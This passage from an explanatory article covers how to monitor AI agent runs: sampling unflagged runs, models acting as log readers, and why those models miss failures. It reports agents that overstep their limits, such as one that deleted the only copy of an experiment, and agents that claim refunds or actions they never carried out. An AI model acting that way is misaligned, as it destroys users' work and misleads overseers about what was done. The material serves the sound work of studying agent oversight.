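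Irreversible actions also deserve extra reading, including those in runs that apparently succeeded. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The benchmark still scored the run as solved. Their safety audit found 65 unsafe actions, 75% of them irreversible. A search for suspicious text patterns missed 77% of the 65. Choosing runs by what the agent was permitted to change is safer than choosing them by the words in the log.

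### Estimating what the alerts missed

Reading flagged runs alone can't reveal recall, so the team also needs a random sample of runs that no alert flagged.

Suppose the shop's rules flag 300 of 30,000 runs in a month and 120 turn out to be real failures. The reviewer also reads 600 of the 29,700 unflagged runs and finds three failures, a rate of 0.5%. Then

estimated missed failures = 29,700 × 3/600 ≈ 149

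estimated recall = 120 / (120 + 149) ≈ 45%

This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only three failures. The 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.1% to 1.45%, so the alerts may have missed anywhere from 31 to 432 failures, and recall could be as low as 22% or as high as 79%. If the reviewer recognises only half the failures, the best estimate of the number missed doubles to 297. If the reviewer had found none, the rule of three would still put the upper limit at 149 missed failures. The shop can still learn from one month of review whether its alerts miss a few failures or most of them.

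Comparing what two readers find in the same sample gives another estimate of how many failures it contains. Suppose a person finds 12 failures, a model finds ten, and eight are on both lists. The person found eight of the model's ten, or 80%. If the person also found about 80% of all the failures, the total is about 12 / 0.8 = 15, one more than the 14 they found between them. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. The method assumes that the two readers miss failures independently. If both tend to overlook the same kinds of failure, their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low.

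### Comparing the request, the claim and the record

An agent's report is weak evidence of what it did. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents in a simulation that compares the final state of a database with the state the task required. Of 1,730 failed runs, 616 were "false successes", in which the agent claimed to have completed an action that the database didn't record. For example, an airline agent might confirm a $686 refund that nobody issued.

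False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This fits the idea that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can see the outcome, but the difference may have other causes because only telecom allowed that check.

A reviewer should therefore check the payment system as well as the agent's message. For the kettle, the two agree, and the reviewer can find the mistake only by also checking what the customer asked for. A reviewer has to compare the customer's request, the agent's claim and the outside system's record.

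Models that judge runs make related mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes judges that accept runs in which the agent completed only part of the task or ignored a condition such as "cheapest" or a specific quantity. These judges also reject successful runs when the change isn't visible on the screen. A program can do part of the comparison more reliably by looking up whether a refund exists and for how much. A reader then only has to interpret the complaint.

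### Tests of models as log readers

A model can read all 1,000 of the shop's runs every day, which would remove the sampling problem if it read them well, but most published tests suggest it would miss or misjudge many.

Rahman and colleagues gave six models recorded runs and asked whether each run contained a mistake and, if so, where the first one was. The table shows four of the models. The share of correct runs that each model flagged is calculated from its reported precision and recall.

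| Model | Coding: failed runs flagged | Coding: correct runs flagged | Computer use: failed runs flagged | Computer use: correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 98% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 48% | 97% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 62% | 34% | 93% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 92% | 51% |

The researchers conclude that models detect failures much more reliably in computer use, where the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 88%. But three quarters of those runs had failed, so a rule that flagged every run would score 86%. On coding, the same rule would score 68%, higher than five of the six models. If 1% of the shop's runs failed and GPT-5.5 performed as it did on coding, each day it would flag eight of the ten failures and about 540 successful runs.

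The science runs are more encouraging. They averaged ten steps, close to the refund agent's seven. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 22 of the 38 failed runs and none of the 64 correct ones. By the rule of three, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 4.7%, which would mean 46 false findings a day at the shop, compared with about six real ones.

Finding the exact step where a run went wrong is harder still. On coding and computer use, no model identified the first mistake in more than a third of the failed runs, although GPT-5.5 came within three steps in about half. In an earlier test, *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), the best model scored 11% on 148 annotated traces.

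High scores for locating mistakes need to be compared with those of a trivial rule, such as always naming the last step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that this rule was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data because of how people had written the labels. On failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replaying the run, the rule was little better than chance. *RecordRoute* (2026) describes a trained model that found the right step in 82% of runs on unfamiliar tasks. On agent frameworks missing from its training, the model found it in 49.0% of runs, while always naming the last step would have found it in 49.4%.

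Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, tested a different skill, recognising technical faults. They caused ten kinds of fault on purpose in five applications made up of several agents, then gave models the traces without the labels. The strongest, DeepSeek-v4-pro, put the right fault first in only 24.8% of faulty runs. Its results for some of the faults are set here beside a plain rule that uses the same evidence:

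| Fault | Among the model's top three answers | A rule for the same fault |
|---|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | 24 of 25 | check the status field |
| Tool takes 15 seconds longer | 11 of 25 | threshold on duration |
| Agent repeats the same call | 2 of 25 | count identical calls |
| Tool returns far too much text | 0 of 25 | compare the size with the baseline |
| Safety check passes a forbidden request | 1 of 25 | none without knowing the policy |

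The researchers had confirmed with a program that every looping run contained at least three identical calls, so a simple count would catch all 25. They didn't measure how many normal runs such a rule would flag. Models recognised some faults better when they could also see a normal run of the same request. This raised the share of oversized responses that the smaller Qwen3-14B recognised by 55 percentage points, but it didn't help with the safety check. A team that uses a model reader should give it a known good run for comparison and use a program for any counting.

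Models released since then may be more accurate at these tasks. A team can test this for its own agent by having a newer model read runs that a person has already labelled.

### Cheap reading and expensive findings

Having a model read the traces costs little. Zhang and colleagues paid $16.45 to have DeepSeek-v4-pro read 275 full traces, some hundreds of thousands of tokens long. A summary with one line per step, showing the step's duration, output size and any repetition, cut the cost to $1.91 without reducing accuracy. The refund agent's runs are much shorter. At the shop's price of $10 per million tokens, reading about 2,100 tokens for each of 1,000 runs would cost $21 a day, roughly a third of what the agent costs.

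Checking the findings costs far more. DeepSeek-v4-pro reported a fault in 3 of 25 fault-free runs, or 12%. At that rate the shop would get about 119 false findings a day, which would cost over $7,000 to check at $60 each. Even a true finding may not matter. *AgentFixer* (2026), a study of an IBM agent's logs, found that many of the problems it detected, especially minor ones, caused no failure because the models corrected or tolerated them.

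A second reading can remove many of the false findings. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) had a model search 20,574 real coding sessions for cases in which the agent had let the developer down. The first reading produced 29,896 findings. Some reflected only the model's idea of good behaviour, and others rested on files that the log didn't contain. A second model pass checked whether the evidence supported each finding and kept 53.9%. People then checked a sample of the remaining findings and judged 93% of them correct. They also checked 30 sessions for cases the search had missed and rated its coverage 1.77 out of 2 on average. Developers often complain when an agent annoys them, which gives the model something to find, but there is no such complaint from the customer with the extra $140.

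Many evaluations measure only precision. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), people checked runs that a model had flagged and agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags, depending on the test. The researchers didn't measure how many failures the model missed, because missed failures are much harder to check in long transcripts.

### Errors that the reader shares with the agent

A model reader may believe the same false statement as the agent. Advani asked five models to judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks, and worded the question five ways. No combination of model and wording achieved an AUROC above 0.65, even when the judge also received the exact requirements of the task. AUROC here is the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Judges gave higher marks to runs that contained confident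 phrases about completion, whether or not the work was done.

These judges came from several companies, so using a different company's model for the review may not solve the problem. A simple classifier trained on labelled runs reached 0.83 by learning which words go with false claims. When both flagged the same number of runs, the classifier found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. Advani labelled the failures partly by the wording of the agent's last message, which could favour such a classifier, but a version that read everything except that message did almost as well.

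Advani also reports an AUROC of 0.54 for judges on a second set of tasks. That result is much weaker evidence, because the judges had to separate agents that falsely claimed success from agents that admitted failure. Neither group had completed its task, so a judge that assessed completion perfectly would have rated them alike and scored 0.5.

The best protection is evidence the agent didn't write itself. A model reader that receives the payment record and the order along with the conversation can detect a missing refund even if the agent confidently said it was issued. Adding a second model that receives only the conversation helps less. Two readers that each miss half the failures will together miss a quarter if their misses are independent, but still half if they miss the same ones.

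### Models assigned to one component

Some engineers already rely on models to read logs continuously. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, a 2026 engineering post, describes how Anthropic replaced its code storage system after the number of daily changes grew more than tenfold. *Agentic Monitoring* (Congdon, 2026) quotes the post's paragraph on monitoring the new system. Each important component has its own chat channel, in which an instance of Claude, called a "superfan", follows only that component's health. Superfans can read the logs and measurements and look for anything strange. The team has kept its ordinary alerts, but according to Anthropic, the superfans detect subtle and new problems that make those alerts seem one-dimensional.

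Anthropic sells Claude, and the quoted paragraph gives no counts of problems found, false findings or missed failures. The superfans also watch storage and code-merging software, where an odd measurement usually has a technical cause, but a wrong refund doesn't produce an odd measurement. Palcuie is more reserved in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, which draws on his work as a reliability engineer at Anthropic. He finds models superhuman at observing logs and traces, but says they still struggle to tell a cause from a coincidence. That makes them more useful for deciding what a person should look at than for deciding what to repair.

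Congdon believes that, thanks to the newest models, agents can already monitor systems much better than people. His own prototype, however, uses fixed rules. An agent reads a service's code and writes a plan for monitoring a change, an ordinary program carries out the plan, and an agent investigates whatever the program flags. He found that this gave cleaner signals and used far fewer tokens than letting an agent watch freely, but he gives no figures.

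A test outside monitoring supports the same conclusion. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), an agent searched a large collection of Slovak web pages for defects, at $2.21 to $2.84 per search. The same model confirmed more defects per run when it just read a well-chosen sample. An advantage of the agent search was that it produced a set of tests that run without a model.

### Turning a finding into a rule, and retiring one

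If a review finds the same mistake every week, an alert should be catching it instead. When the reviewer discovers the kettle refund, the shop should first count mismatches between refunds and prices in recent runs to find out how common the mistake is. Then it can apply the noticing test to choose between a hard limit, a page, a ticket and continued review. If it chooses an alert, it must check that the rule fires on the kettle run and doesn't fire on a sample of correct refunds before the rule notifies anyone.

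False findings need a record too. ZenBusiness' *Automating Observability* describes a weekly job in which a model compares the company's error logs with the previous week's. The model first reads a list of patterns that the team has confirmed as harmless. When someone closes a ticket as not worth fixing, its pattern goes on the list. If a problem returns, the job comments on the old ticket instead of opening a new one. If a problem disappears, the model suggests closing the ticket, and a person decides. ZenBusiness reports that the list improves the results more than the model does, but gives no measurements. Such a list can also hide failures. If "payment timeout" is on it, the model will ignore the timeouts that make the agent pay twice, so each entry should have an expiry date.

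The model reader's instructions should let it report problems the team did not expect. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends starting with a broad question, such as whether there are any errors, and offering an "other" category with an explanation. Otherwise the model will sort every problem into the categories the team already knew.

The shop can remove an alert when a hard limit has made the failure impossible, when another alert always fires earlier for the same problem, or when its false alarms do more harm than the failures it catches. A long silence alone doesn't justify removal, because the failure may be rare or the rule may be broken. Before removing an alert, the shop can stop sending it but keep recording when it would have fired, and have the reviewer check those runs for a few months. If a deliberate test shows that the rule still works and none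 of the recorded cases needed attention sooner than the review found them, the shop loses little by removing the alert.

### What daily reading can replace

If a model reads every log each night, some failures no longer need a fixed rule. A daily comparison that never missed a duplicate refund would cut the value of the duplicate-refund alert from $16,600 a year to $2,200. If the nightly reading has only a four-in-five chance of catching a duplicate each night, the average delay without the alert is 24 × (1/0.8 − 1/2) = 18 hours. The alert is then worth 4 × 50 × (18 − 1) = $3,400 a year, barely more than the $3,120 that its false alarms cost. Nightly reading is even better suited to problems such as a worsening tone or a slow rise in unhelpful answers, because nobody has to define them in advance.

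Rules remain necessary for harm that builds up within hours, such as a loop that spends the month's budget before midnight. They are also better for anything a program can count, as the repeated calls in the test by Zhang and colleagues show. A job that never ran, like Wu's daily analysis, leaves no log for a reviewer to read. In Anthropic's guide for on-call teams, *How monitor-watch prompts work*, Claude can check the dashboards on a schedule or investigate an alert, but a threshold in another program still sets off the alert.

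Daily reading also requires one new rule, because an empty channel can mean either that nothing failed that day or that the reader crashed. The shop could add a copy of the kettle run to what the model reads every night. If the morning report doesn't list that run by nine o'clock, a missing-event alert opens a ticket.
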